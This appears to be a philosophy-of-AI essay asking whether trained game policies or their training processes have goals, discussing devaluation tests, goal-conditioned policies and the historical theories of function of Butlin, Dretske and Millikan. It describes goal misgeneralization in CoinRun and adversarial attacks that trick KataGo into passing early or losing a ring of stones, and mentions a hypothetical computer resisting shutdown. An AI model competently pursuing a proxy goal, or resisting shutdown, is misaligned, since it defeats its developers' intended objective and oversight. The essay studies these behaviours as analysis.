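Shah concludes that calling something goal-directed is a way of predicting what it will do in new circumstances. After the rule change, the prediction "it will try to win" is still correct for the minimax player, but not for the table.

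The minimax player succeeds only because it receives the new rules. If "three in a row is good" were hard-coded and nobody changed that line, it would lose in the same way as the table. The rats that had not tasted the sucrose again were in a similar position. A test of whether a system responds to a change has to give the system a way to detect the change.

A chess policy head has no input that specifies its goal. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained takes a fixed-length, 77-symbol description of the position and a code for the move to evaluate. The description includes the pieces, whose turn it is and which castling moves are still possible. It doesn't include the rule that checkmate wins, so nobody can change the input to tell the network that checkmate now loses. More training could change its play, but the devaluation test doesn't allow any.

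A programmer can change a search program's goal by reversing the line that scores a finished game, and the program then applies all of its lookahead to the new goal. Even if a policy head looks ahead internally, researchers haven't found a comparable change to make in its weights.

The full AlphaZero program would pass only in part. In the invented position with the queen sacrifice, after Black has recaptured, White's rook can give checkmate on d8. If the scoring of finished games were reversed, the search would find that the mate loses and choose another move, but the policy head alone would still play the mate. Earlier in the game, most simulations stop before checkmate, so the search relies on a value head that still evaluates positions by the old rule. The program would therefore pursue the new goal near the end of a game and something closer to the old one before that. To switch completely,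 it would need either a new network or a search that reaches the end of the game from every position, which is impossible in practice.

### Won games that the network doesn't finish

The goal can also change less drastically than when a rule is reversed. In a completely won position, avoiding mistakes and finishing the game matter more than gaining a further advantage. The distilled networks handle this badly, as in the game where one chose a mate in five over a mate in three.

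This happens partly because they store values coarsely. Ruoss and colleagues used 128 equal grades, the top one covering every win percentage above about 99.2. Several moves often fall into that grade, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary. The delay is dangerous because small risks add up. A network with a 0.5% chance of spoiling the win on each move would keep the win 98.5% of the time over three more moves, but only 74% over sixty.

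Stockfish's help in the Lichess games was meant for such positions. Stockfish chose among the network's five highest-rated moves only when all five had a predicted win percentage above 99 and its own evaluation agreed.

The network's lack of search does little to explain why it puts off wins, even though the delay looks like a failure to pursue winning. A search program that gave every win exactly the same score would also have no basis for choosing a mate in three over a mate in five, and could keep postponing the win. Stockfish finishes games because it counts the moves to mate. The training labels left out that count, so the network could not learn it from them.

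### A coin in the wrong place

The policy head has no input for information about the new goal. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied a case in which the information was visible but the policy did not use it. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. Collecting a coin earned the reward, and in training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it and continued to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

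They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for something that no longer matched the reward. Under their formal definition, which adapts Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation but still looks more like an agent than a device.

The same researchers built a game in which an agent collects keys to open chests. Only the chests gave a reward. In training, keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys were plentiful, the agent still collected more than it could use.

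In CoinRun, unlike in Shah's reversed rule, the reward never changed. During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" led to almost the same actions, and they led to different ones only once the coin was moved. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the agent much better at collecting it. The agent therefore failed because its training levels hardly ever rewarded it for distinguishing the coin from the right-hand end, and a fast policy can learn this distinction when training does reward it.

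### Far from the training data

Millidge expected trained policies to stay close to past behaviour in unfamiliar situations. According to the table in *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized optimizer is constrained by the function it has learned. A commenter on the same page says that an amortized policy may look like a direct optimizer in training and diverge arbitrarily far from one elsewhere. The two statements are compatible because a policy that keeps doing what used to work can end up very far from the objective, as the CoinRun agent did.

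Results from Go suggest that adding search doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attackers trained specifically to beat KataGo. An early attacker, which human amateurs could easily beat, tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on the official count. It won over 99% of its games against KataGo without search and more than half when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman.

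A later attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked in over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help.

The search didn't protect KataGo reliably because it relies on the network's evaluations. If the network rates the ring as safe, few simulations explore the moves that capture it, and the program detects the danger too late. Search corrects the network's mistakes when it looks far enough ahead to reach their consequences, but it can't correct all of them. Millidge's claim about unfamiliar situations therefore applies to programs that combine learned evaluation with search as well as to fast policies, but much less to a search that needs only the rules.

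The claim also needs a measure of how far a situation is from the training data. If "far from the training data" just means "where the policy fails", the claim is true by definition. Almost every position in the middle of a chess game is new to the distilled network, yet it usually plays well there. The Sokoban network solved a level 16 times the area of its training levels after researchers strengthened some of its weights. Leela's network, however, misses sacrifices in positions that look ordinary.

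Knowing how a policy was trained can sometimes provide an independent measure. Shah gives the example of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can guess that it has never faced an opponent who stands still to turn invisible, and that it will probably respond badly. In such cases, knowing about a policy's training helps more in predicting its behaviour than knowing its goal.

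### Policies that find out what pays

Meta-learned policies learn to adapt to new tasks through their memory because each training episode brings a different task. Researchers can measure how well these policies adapt in tasks simple enough to have a known best strategy.

Suppose a player has two pulls left and can choose between two slot machines. Machine A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Machine B pays 1 with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two pulls on A pay 1.10 on average. B's first pull pays only 0.5 on average, but it also provides information. After a win, B's expected payout rises to 2/3, so the player should stay. After a loss, it falls to 1/3, so the player should switch to A. The total is

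$$0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.55\approx1.108,$$

which is slightly more than 1.10. With two pulls left the player should try B, and with one pull left it should choose A. A player that always gets such decisions right, given what it could know, is called Bayes-optimal.

In 2020, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on prediction tasks and on choices between two uncertain options like these. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal players. A Bayes-optimal player keeps a summary of its observations, such as the number of wins and losses on each machine. To see whether the networks kept similar information, the researchers learned a translation between a network's memory and this summary, then checked whether a player that continued from the translated state gave the same outputs. The outputs were approximately the same, so the networks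 seemed to keep track of much the same information.

Unlike the table for noughts and crosses, such a policy can adapt without any change to its weights. When the better machine changes from one episode to the next, the policy finds the new one rather than repeating a fixed action that was rewarded in training.

The network's flexibility is still limited. Payouts were always good during training, so if they began to cost money but the network received the same signal as before, it would presumably keep choosing the machine that paid most often. It has learned to find out where the reward is, not what counts as a reward. Its expectations about payout rates also come from its training tasks. A network trained where every payout rate is equally likely would explore too much in a casino where all the machines pay at nearly the same rate.

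### Policies that take a goal as input

The other way to make a fast policy flexible is to give it a description of the desired outcome along with the situation. Such a goal-conditioned policy is trained on many different goals. A chess network, for example, could receive an extra symbol for "win", "draw" or "lose" and be trained on all three. An experimenter could then change its goal between two moves without retraining it. It would pass Shah's test for these three goals but not for one it had never been trained on, such as winning without losing a bishop.

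In 2025, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that a policy with a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning the probability that each action leads to each new situation. Their proof recovers the model from the policy's choices. In a simplified version, a robot pushes a crate on ice. Each push makes the crate slide with an unknown probability $p$, and the robot can always put the crate back and try again.

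The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. Either it goes through the left door, pushes the crate $m$ times and sees it slide at most $k$ times, or it goes through the right door, pushes the crate $m$ times and sees it slide more than $k$ times. The robot's choice of door is therefore a prediction about how often the crate will slide. If $k$ is very small, it should go right, and if $k$ is close to $m$, it should go left. The experimenter repeats the test for each $k$ and notes the smallest value, $k^*$, at which the robot goes left. The estimated probability that a push makes the crate slide is $k^*/m$.

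The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that for every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. One of the two alternatives always has a probability of at least 1/2, so whichever one the robot chooses has a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/2$. If $X$ is the number of slides, its choices at $k^*$ and $k^*-1$ therefore imply that

$$P(X\le k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad P(X\ge k^*)\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2}.$$

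So $k^*$ can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, then gives

$$\left|\frac{k^*}{m}-p\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{m(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.7, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the goals involve 100 pushes, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. With 10,000 pushes, it is within 0.007. Asking the same questions about other actions recovers the rest of the model. Someone with only the policy could work out how the environment behaves, so the policy must contain that information.

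The theorem requires near-optimal performance on every goal of a given length, including useless ones about counting slides, and a network that does well on most useful goals may not meet that standard. It also assumes a finite environment that the policy can observe completely and in which every situation can be reached from every other. Chess doesn't meet the last condition because captured pieces don't come back. Short goals give only a loose estimate, and Richens and colleagues show that a policy optimizing only for immediate outcomes need not have learned a model. The theorem doesn't cover a policy head with a single fixed goal.

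The theorem also doesn't establish how the policy stores or uses the model. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy it too, since an experimenter could query the table in the same way. Broad competence therefore implies knowledge of the environment, but not that the policy uses this knowledge to search when choosing an action. The knowledge also isn't a goal, since the experimenter supplies the goal with each query.

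### No goal or a narrow one

A fast policy can pass any particular version of these tests if its training covers the change. A commenter on *Goals and short descriptions* pointed out that, with unlimited time and storage, one could train a fast system on so many of a search program's answers that the two became equivalent. A search program also has limits, set by its rules, its computing time and any learned evaluations it uses. Passing is therefore a matter of degree, and it is useful to know which changes of goal and situation a system can handle and how many of them it practised in training.

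Failure is harder to interpret. Under Shah's reversed rule, the lookup table for noughts and crosses completes a row and loses. A minimax player with the old rule written into its code would do the same. This is bad play for someone who wants to win, but it is what one would expect of someone who wants three in a row. The reversed rule therefore shows that neither player pursues winning as such, but it leaves open whether they pursue three in a row.

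Changing the situation while keeping the desired outcome the same can distinguish the minimax player from the table. On a four-by-four board, the minimax player can still find new ways to get three in a row, which is a good reason to say that it has a narrow goal. The table has no entries for the new positions, so somebody would have to write them. The old board has at most 19,683 arrangements of noughts, crosses and empty squares, and the new one has about 43 million.

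By this standard, the CoinRun agent also has a narrow goal, since it reaches the end of levels with obstacles in unfamiliar places. Similarly, AlphaZero's policy head can't respond when checkmate becomes a loss, but it finds ways to checkmate from many positions it has never seen. That is better evidence of a narrow goal of winning under the standard rules than of no goal. An overtrained rat is harder to classify. It keeps pressing a lever after it stops wanting the food, so food isn't the goal of that action, but it might still cross the cage to reach the lever if someone moved it.

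Any failure can count as success at some narrower goal, even the contrived goal of making exactly the moves in the table. Shah excludes such goals but admits that he has no theoretical way to draw the line. In practice, we can infer a narrow goal from behaviour in one set of situations and check whether it predicts behaviour in others. For the CoinRun agent, "reach the end wall" and "keep moving right" both fit its behaviour in the levels where the coin was moved. A mirrored level, with the end wall on the left, would separate them. An agent that turned round and ran to the wall would have a narrow goal, while one that kept pushing against the right-hand edge would have something closer to a habit.

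## Whether the goal belongs to the training process

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, although training had rewarded it only for the coin. One interpretation is that the goal of getting coins belonged to the training process, and the finished network only carries out the behavior that training produced. On this view, AlphaZero's self-play loop pursued winning. Once the loop stops, nothing pursues winning, and the policy head keeps producing the kind of moves that won during self-play.

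### Instincts and natural selection

Biologists describe organisms in a similar way. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, think of an organism as executing adaptations rather than trying to maximize its fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes. Natural selection can only spread traits that worked for an animal's ancestors, so it can't tailor the animal's behaviour to its current situation.

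Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, illustrated the idea in 2007 with taste buds. People who liked sugar and fat left more descendants when calories were scarce, and people still like them now that calories are no longer scarce. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* says that if taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Tastes don't shift this way, so taste buds fail what amounts to a devaluation test with fitness as the outcome.

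People in this example still have goals. Someone who wants chocolate can plan a trip to the shop and take another route if the road is closed. Yudkowsky argues that people don't have the goal of maximizing fitness, which is compatible with their having many other goals. The same argument applied to a trained network supports the claim that the network doesn't pursue its training objective as such, but not the stronger claim that it pursues nothing.

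One reader objected that Deep Blue, the chess computer, also just executes instructions, and that it plays for good positions by executing them. Another replied that Deep Blue evaluates its positions as it plays, while animals don't evaluate their fitness. A policy head resembles the animals in this respect, since no part of the program scores the positions its moves would lead to.

Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationales" for reasons that explain an animal's behaviour although the animal doesn't know them. *Nature's Mind* (2005) gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants only react to a chemical and have no concept of hygiene or death. Dennett asks who recognised the reason for such a behaviour, and answers, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

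That answer supports the training proposal less than it first seems to, because Dennett doesn't attribute the animal's reason to some other mind. According to Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Dennett's later account allows organisms to have reasons for what they do, even though they can't represent those reasons to themselves.

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, also argues that an inventor is just one more user, with little authority over what the invention is for. Someone may set out to build a new alarm clock and produce something that is only good as a paperweight. The opinion of a robot's designers is useful evidence, but the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they didn't foresee. This is the normal case for trained networks, since developers write the objective but not the design that training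 produces.

### Process and product

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished the triggering cause of a behaviour from its structuring cause. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ring. The electrician's earlier wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why pressing that button rings a bell instead of opening the garage. In the invented chess position, the arrangement of pieces triggers the queen sacrifice, and training is the structuring cause.

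Dretske's account of animals that learn suggests that the goal of winning need not be left in the past with the structuring cause. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. A connection forms between a state of its visual system and pecking, partly because that state occurs when red pellets are present. From then on, Dretske says, the bird's own thought that there are red pellets in front of it governs its pecking. He didn't say the same of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season, but evolution, rather than any learning by the plant, connected that state to the colour change.

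Training a network resembles both learning and evolution. One set of weights changes step by step in response to feedback, as an animal changes over its lifetime. But a program outside the network makes the changes, and in expert iteration each round can start with a new apprentice, which is more like a new generation. Dretske's distinction supports the view that the policy acts for its own reasons if training is the policy's own learning, and the view that it doesn't if training is more like evolution.

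In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. In his formal scheme, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", which then handles a task. High skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build in their own knowledge or supply almost unlimited data. On this account, AlphaZero's policy head is a skill program, and whatever intelligence there is lies in the training. There may not be much, since training took 44 million games, 440 times as many as someone who plays 100,000 in a lifetime.

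The argument needs a further premise to apply to goals. Someone who could no longer learn anything could still go to the kitchen for a glass of water. Acquiring a skill and using it to get something are different abilities, and Chollet's definition covers only the first. By that definition, a meta-learned policy also has some intelligence of its own after training, because it becomes skilled at new tasks while its weights stay fixed.

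Mikulik (2019), who worked with Hubinger on the definition of a mesa-optimizer, makes a more direct argument in *Utility ≠ Reward*. He points out that a policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which the training program uses only between actions to adjust the policy. He concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. At best, the policy contains its own objective that matches the reward.

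Mikulik leaves open whether trained policies are more like bottle caps, which pursue nothing, or like humans, who have goals. Evolution optimized humans for replication, yet few people donate sperm or eggs, and many want a family or a legacy. By his argument, the fact that training optimized a policy for winning doesn't show either that the policy is trying to win or that only the training was.

Skalse (2019) questions whether training should be called "goal-directed". *Two senses of “optimizer”* distinguishes systems that solve optimization problems from systems that push their environment in a particular direction, and suggests reserving "goal-directed" for the second kind. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, is an optimizer in the first sense, as is a program that solves systems of linear constraints. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up its actions in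 a table runs no optimization algorithm when it acts, but after enough training it reliably steers its environment. By this usage, a fast policy that wins games is goal-directed even if the gradient descent that produced it is not.

A commenter objected that no program only solves a problem, because every computation changes the physical computer it runs on. Skalse had anticipated this in the post, where he compares a computer that solves large linear problems very quickly with one that also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both change their own circuits, but only the second acts to keep itself running. Gradient descent in its usual form is like the first, because it changes stored numbers but does nothing to keep the training run going.

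### Functions and goals from a history

On a rival view, history still matters, but the resulting goal belongs to the policy. This view starts from theories of biological function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan applied a related idea to the mind. On her view, when we say what an animal wants, we are making a best guess about what selection or learning designed its parts to do.

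Wright's proposal counts too many effects as functions. In a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, yet poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Later theories therefore limit functions to effects with certain kinds of history, such as natural selection and learning from feedback.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this to trained networks. Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. He argues that this is also true of AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, a program shows it an image, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts the weights, but its answers never affect which image comes next. By contrast, when a network learns Atari games from the score, a move that earns no points may lead to a place where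 points are available. The network's learning rule credits moves for the later rewards they made possible.

Butlin proposes that something is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if it meets two conditions.

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences that process, and the process works to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole stretch of interaction.

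On Butlin's definition, a program that only plans, using a model its programmer supplied, isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned anything. Shah's search program for noughts and crosses therefore has no goals in Butlin's sense, although its code contains the rule for winning. Butlin also says his account isn't meant to capture psychologists' distinction between goal-directed action and habit. A rat that presses a lever purely out of habit could still count as pursuing a goal, even if it fails a devaluation test, because the habit came from learning that was sensitive to later rewards.

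### A policy that pursues something else

Mikulik describes a policy trained in mazes where the exit door is always red and reaching it earns the reward. In new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, the trained policy might still find the exit, it might twitch or walk into walls, or it might walk skilfully to a red object in every maze. This is a thought experiment, but the CoinRun agent behaved much like the third case, skilfully making its way to the end of the level.

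Suppose two networks start from different random weights and receive the same training, but one learns to look for doors and the other for red things. If the goal belongs to the training process, both cases involve the same goal, and this description omits the most useful fact about how the networks differ. Training explains the preference for red, since red and the exit always appeared together. But nothing in the training program rewarded redness, so the goal of reaching red things can't belong to the program, and if anything has it, the policy does.

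The case is also awkward for views on which a policy's training history determines its goal. Dennett mentions Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a feature and selection *for* it. A sieve that lets small balls through may select green ones if all the small balls happen to be green, but it selects them for their size. Training likewise favoured policies that went to red doors, but it favoured them for reaching the exit. The policy that walks to red objects would then have the goal of reaching exits and fail at it in every maze, even though it navigates skilfully. Attributing that goal makes sense as a standard for judging the policy, and a developer would call the policy a failure, but it is a poor way to predict where the policy will go.

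One could say instead that training selected for approaching red things, because that was how the policy earned its reward. Millikan accepts that what a trait was selected for can be vague, though she thinks only within narrow limits. Here both candidates fall within those limits, and they require different behavior in the new mazes.

### A copy that arose by chance

Suppose that random electrical noise fills a computer's memory with the exact weights of AlphaZero's policy head. The weights take up 440 million bits, so the chance of this is $2^{-440{,}000{,}000}$, and the case matters only for what it implies about the concept of a goal. The copy plays the same moves as the original, and anything a researcher could find inside one network is also inside the other.

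Both views based on history deny that the copy has a goal, because no training process optimized it to win and no feedback shaped it. Butlin accepts the same conclusion about Swampman, philosophers' example of a perfect replica of a human adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Someone playing against the copy would disagree, because assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves as well as it predicts the original's.

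A more realistic version of this problem arises in biology. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that, on the standard historical account, a new trait that helps bacteria survive has no function until selection has acted on it. Trained networks can also gain new traits, as the Sokoban network did when researchers strengthened the weights that extend its routes. No feedback had favoured the stronger weights, so they have no function on a strict historical account. On a rival theory, a trait's function is what it contributes to a goal. This would give the edited weights a function immediately, but it requires an independent account of the network's goal.

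Butlin's main defence is that accounts based on what happens at the moment of action can't distinguish AlexNet from the Atari network. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, yet they respond for different reasons. This defence isn't conclusive, because the networks also differ in what they can affect now. The Atari network's outputs change what happens in the game, while AlexNet's labels don't change the images. AlexNet would therefore score zero for any goal about the images on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which uses only present behaviour, because every label leads to the same result.

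An ordinary copy of the weights on another computer doesn't raise the difficulty, because training still explains the file's contents. A gene copied into a new cell likewise keeps its evolutionary history.

### A frozen policy and one still in training

Suppose developers stop training one of two identical, partly trained networks and continue training the other. Until the next update, both networks choose each move with the same probability, so their behaviour during that time gives no reason to attribute a goal to only one of them.

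Butlin considers an account on which an agent is anything that can learn in the right way. An untrained network with random weights would already be an agent on this account, and it would stop being one when its developers froze its weights. He prefers to say that an output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it. The network then becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of its behaviour, and remains one after training ends. This fits what happens in games, where an untrained network plays at random and a frozen policy head plays well.

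Attributing the goal to training is partly right. Mistakes tend to shrink as long as training continues, which the frozen network's moves don't show. If the programmer reverses the rule for scoring games, the updates push the network towards losing, while the frozen copy plays as before. An answer under *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* suggests that a system is more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from different starting points and despite obstacles. By that test, the network and its training program together are a strong optimizer for the training objective, while the frozen network is a strong optimizer only for outcomes it has already learned to reach.

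The combination, however, takes thousands of updates to respond to a changed rule. Within a single game it can respond only with the current weights, so someone playing against the network learns little from knowing that training is still going on.

### A student of a searching teacher

Distillation gives the student a different objective from the teacher's. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations, while Stockfish searches for moves that win. If the student inherited its training objective, its goal would be to imitate Stockfish's evaluations.

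But imitation is a strange goal to attribute to the network's play. A player who wanted to agree with Stockfish as often as possible over a whole game would steer towards simple positions, where Stockfish is easy to predict. Nothing in the training rewards this, because the positions came from a fixed set of human games and the network's answers didn't affect which one came next. The network reproduces evaluations one at a time, but the moves it plays usually lead towards a win, so winning describes where its games are heading better than imitation does.

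Butlin denies that such a student is an agent. He discusses a network trained on correct answers to copy a reinforcement learner. The copied actions are useful because of where the training data came from, but the student's own learning is not sensitive to this. He says the same of language models that have only learned to predict text. When such a model writes, each word becomes part of its next input, but its training never rewarded a word for what it made possible later.

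AlphaZero's policy head is harder to classify. Each update only trains the network to imitate visit counts, which would make it a mimic, but the searches that produced those counts found which moves lead to wins. The relevant process satisfies both of Butlin's conditions if it is the whole loop of search and updates, but not if it is only the update. Butlin's definition doesn't specify which one to use.

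The experiment by Miłosz and colleagues shows how much depends on this. When they trained a distilled network further on its own games, they scored each move by

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the expected score, between 0 and 1, for the player to move, and $s'$ is the position after the move. Subtracting $v(s')$ from 1 converts the opponent's expected score into the player's own. If a player expects 0.6 before a move and the opponent expects 0.3 after it, the move gets $0.7-0.6=0.1$, and training makes it more likely. This is the kind of learning that Butlin requires, since it rewards a move for the position it leads to.

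On the narrow reading, then, the network had no goals at the start of the experiment and was acquiring some by the end, although it played only slightly better. A theory may distinguish two cases in which behaviour hardly differs, but such a distinction is little help in predicting what the network will do, which is most of what people want to know when they ask about its goals.

### Whether gradient descent pursues anything

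All of this has taken for granted that a training process can have a goal. Gradient descent changes the weights by a simple rule,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ its slope in each direction and $\eta$ the size of the step. The rule uses only the slope at the current weights. It makes no predictions about later steps and never accepts a worse loss now in return for a better one afterwards.

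A loss with a single weight $x$ shows what this can lead to. Let

$$L(x)=(x^2-1)^2+0.3x .$$

The loss curve has two valleys, one near $x=-1.04$ with a loss of about −0.31 and one near $x=0.96$ with a loss of about 0.29. At $x=0.5$ the slope is −1.2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.62, and further steps take it into the worse valley. A method that could survey the whole curve would go left, over the hill, to the better one. Large networks may get stuck this way less often, because with millions of weights there is usually some direction that leads down, but the update rule still uses only the local slope.

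A ball rolling downhill also follows the local slope, and we can explain its motion without saying that it wants to reach the valley. Gradient descent is a better candidate for having a goal than the ball or natural selection, because its program contains an explicit objective, the loss, which people can replace to get a different result. Still, knowing that it follows the slope of the loss is enough to predict each step, so attributing a goal to it adds little except as a summary of many steps.

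Philosophers have had much the same argument about evolution. Dennett recommends taking the intentional stance towards natural selection, for instance by asking why it would be best for a bird to lay exactly four eggs. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that a purely physical description misses real patterns, but objects that attributing beliefs to natural selection adds nothing to the explanation. He says natural selection "simply does what she 'desires' to do". The objection also applies to gradient descent, which has something like a desire in its loss function but nothing that works like a belief about how to satisfy it.

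Reasoning from the designer to the design carries a further risk. Dennett used natural selection to argue that human thoughts get their meaning from a process that designed people, just as a computer's states get theirs from a programmer. Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett’s position*, replies that this misunderstands how natural selection works. If a process doesn't have goals in the relevant sense, it can't give them to its products. Attributing the goal to training would then leave both fast policies and training without goals.

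### Whether self-play with search is different

AlphaZero's training loop includes search as well as gradient descent. The search compares possible futures and applies the rule for winning, so it has a goal by almost any of the standards discussed so far. Butlin's standard is the exception if the search uses only rules that someone supplied.

The goal extends only to the game being played. The search looks for moves that win this game, not for games that would teach the network most. The training loop also doesn't aim at becoming a stronger player in the way a person might. In self-play, every win for one side is a loss for the other, so the program's average score against itself is always one half, however good it gets. AlphaGo Zero's loop did test for progress, since a new network replaced the previous best only if it won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test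 and updated a single network continually, and its playing strength rose over nine hours although no part of the loop measured it.

Some training programs do direct their own learning to a degree. Miłosz and colleagues made the randomness of each move depend on how open the game still was. They measured this by the entropy of the predicted result,

$$\tau=-\sum_{o}p_o\ln p_o ,$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of a win, a draw or a loss, and they raised each move's probability to the power $1/\tau$ before choosing. If all three results are equally likely, $\tau$ is 1.10, and a move that the network rates twice as highly as another is 1.9 times as likely to be played. If one side is 98% certain to win and the other results have 1% each, $\tau$ is 0.11, and the same preference becomes about 490 to 1. The program thus finishes decided games quickly and saves its experiments for open positions.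 This makes training more efficient, but the researchers worked out the strategy and the program applies it as a fixed rule.

"Training pursued winning" therefore loosely describes three things. The search pursued wins in individual games, gradient descent reduced the difference between the network's outputs and its targets, and the developers wanted a strong player and arranged the parts to produce one.

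### Goals in both

Training and the finished policy can both be said to have goals, in different senses. The training process has an objective because its program computes a quantity and changes the network to improve that quantity. The policy has a goal, if it has one, because it reliably brings about some outcome in its environment from many situations. The two are not guaranteed to match, but they often do because of how the policy was trained.

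Giving a word two senses can make almost any dispute disappear, so this answer could be an empty compromise. It is useful only if the two goals lead to different expectations. For a policy whose training has ended, the three answers differ in what they lead us to expect, as follows.

| After training ends | Only training had the goal | The policy's history gives it the goal | Both have goals, in different senses |
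|---|---|---|---|
| New positions, same rules | Learned responses may or may not carry over | The policy ought to win, and a loss is a failure of function | It finds new ways to the outcome it learned to reach |
| The training objective and a close substitute separate | Performance falls, in no particular direction | The original objective is still the standard | The policy may pursue the substitute competently |
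| The rule for winning changes | No response | No response, and the old standard remains | No response, and the old goal continues |
| Training resumes with a new objective | Behaviour shifts towards the new objective | The policy gradually gains a new goal | Behaviour shifts, but the old goal may persist for a while |

The historical answer makes few predictions of its own because it mainly defines what counts as success. It is compatible with the answer that attributes goals to both, and a defender could use Butlin's account to set the standard for success and present behaviour to predict what the policy will do. Attributing the goal to training alone does make a prediction, at least in the strong form, on which the policy has no direction of its own. The CoinRun agent counts against this form because it failed in a very definite direction.

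For chess, the most informative experiment in the table would be to resume training under the reversed rule, but nobody seems to have tried it with a strong fast policy. Results from Miłosz and colleagues suggest what might happen without search. In their training, the network learns only from moves it tries, and it never learned to play a winning move that the original network had rated as very unlikely. A policy retrained to lose would rarely try moves it had all but ruled out, such as leaving its king open to an immediate mate, so those would probably be among the last it learned. Until then, the policy would still defend its king even though the training program had the goal of losing.
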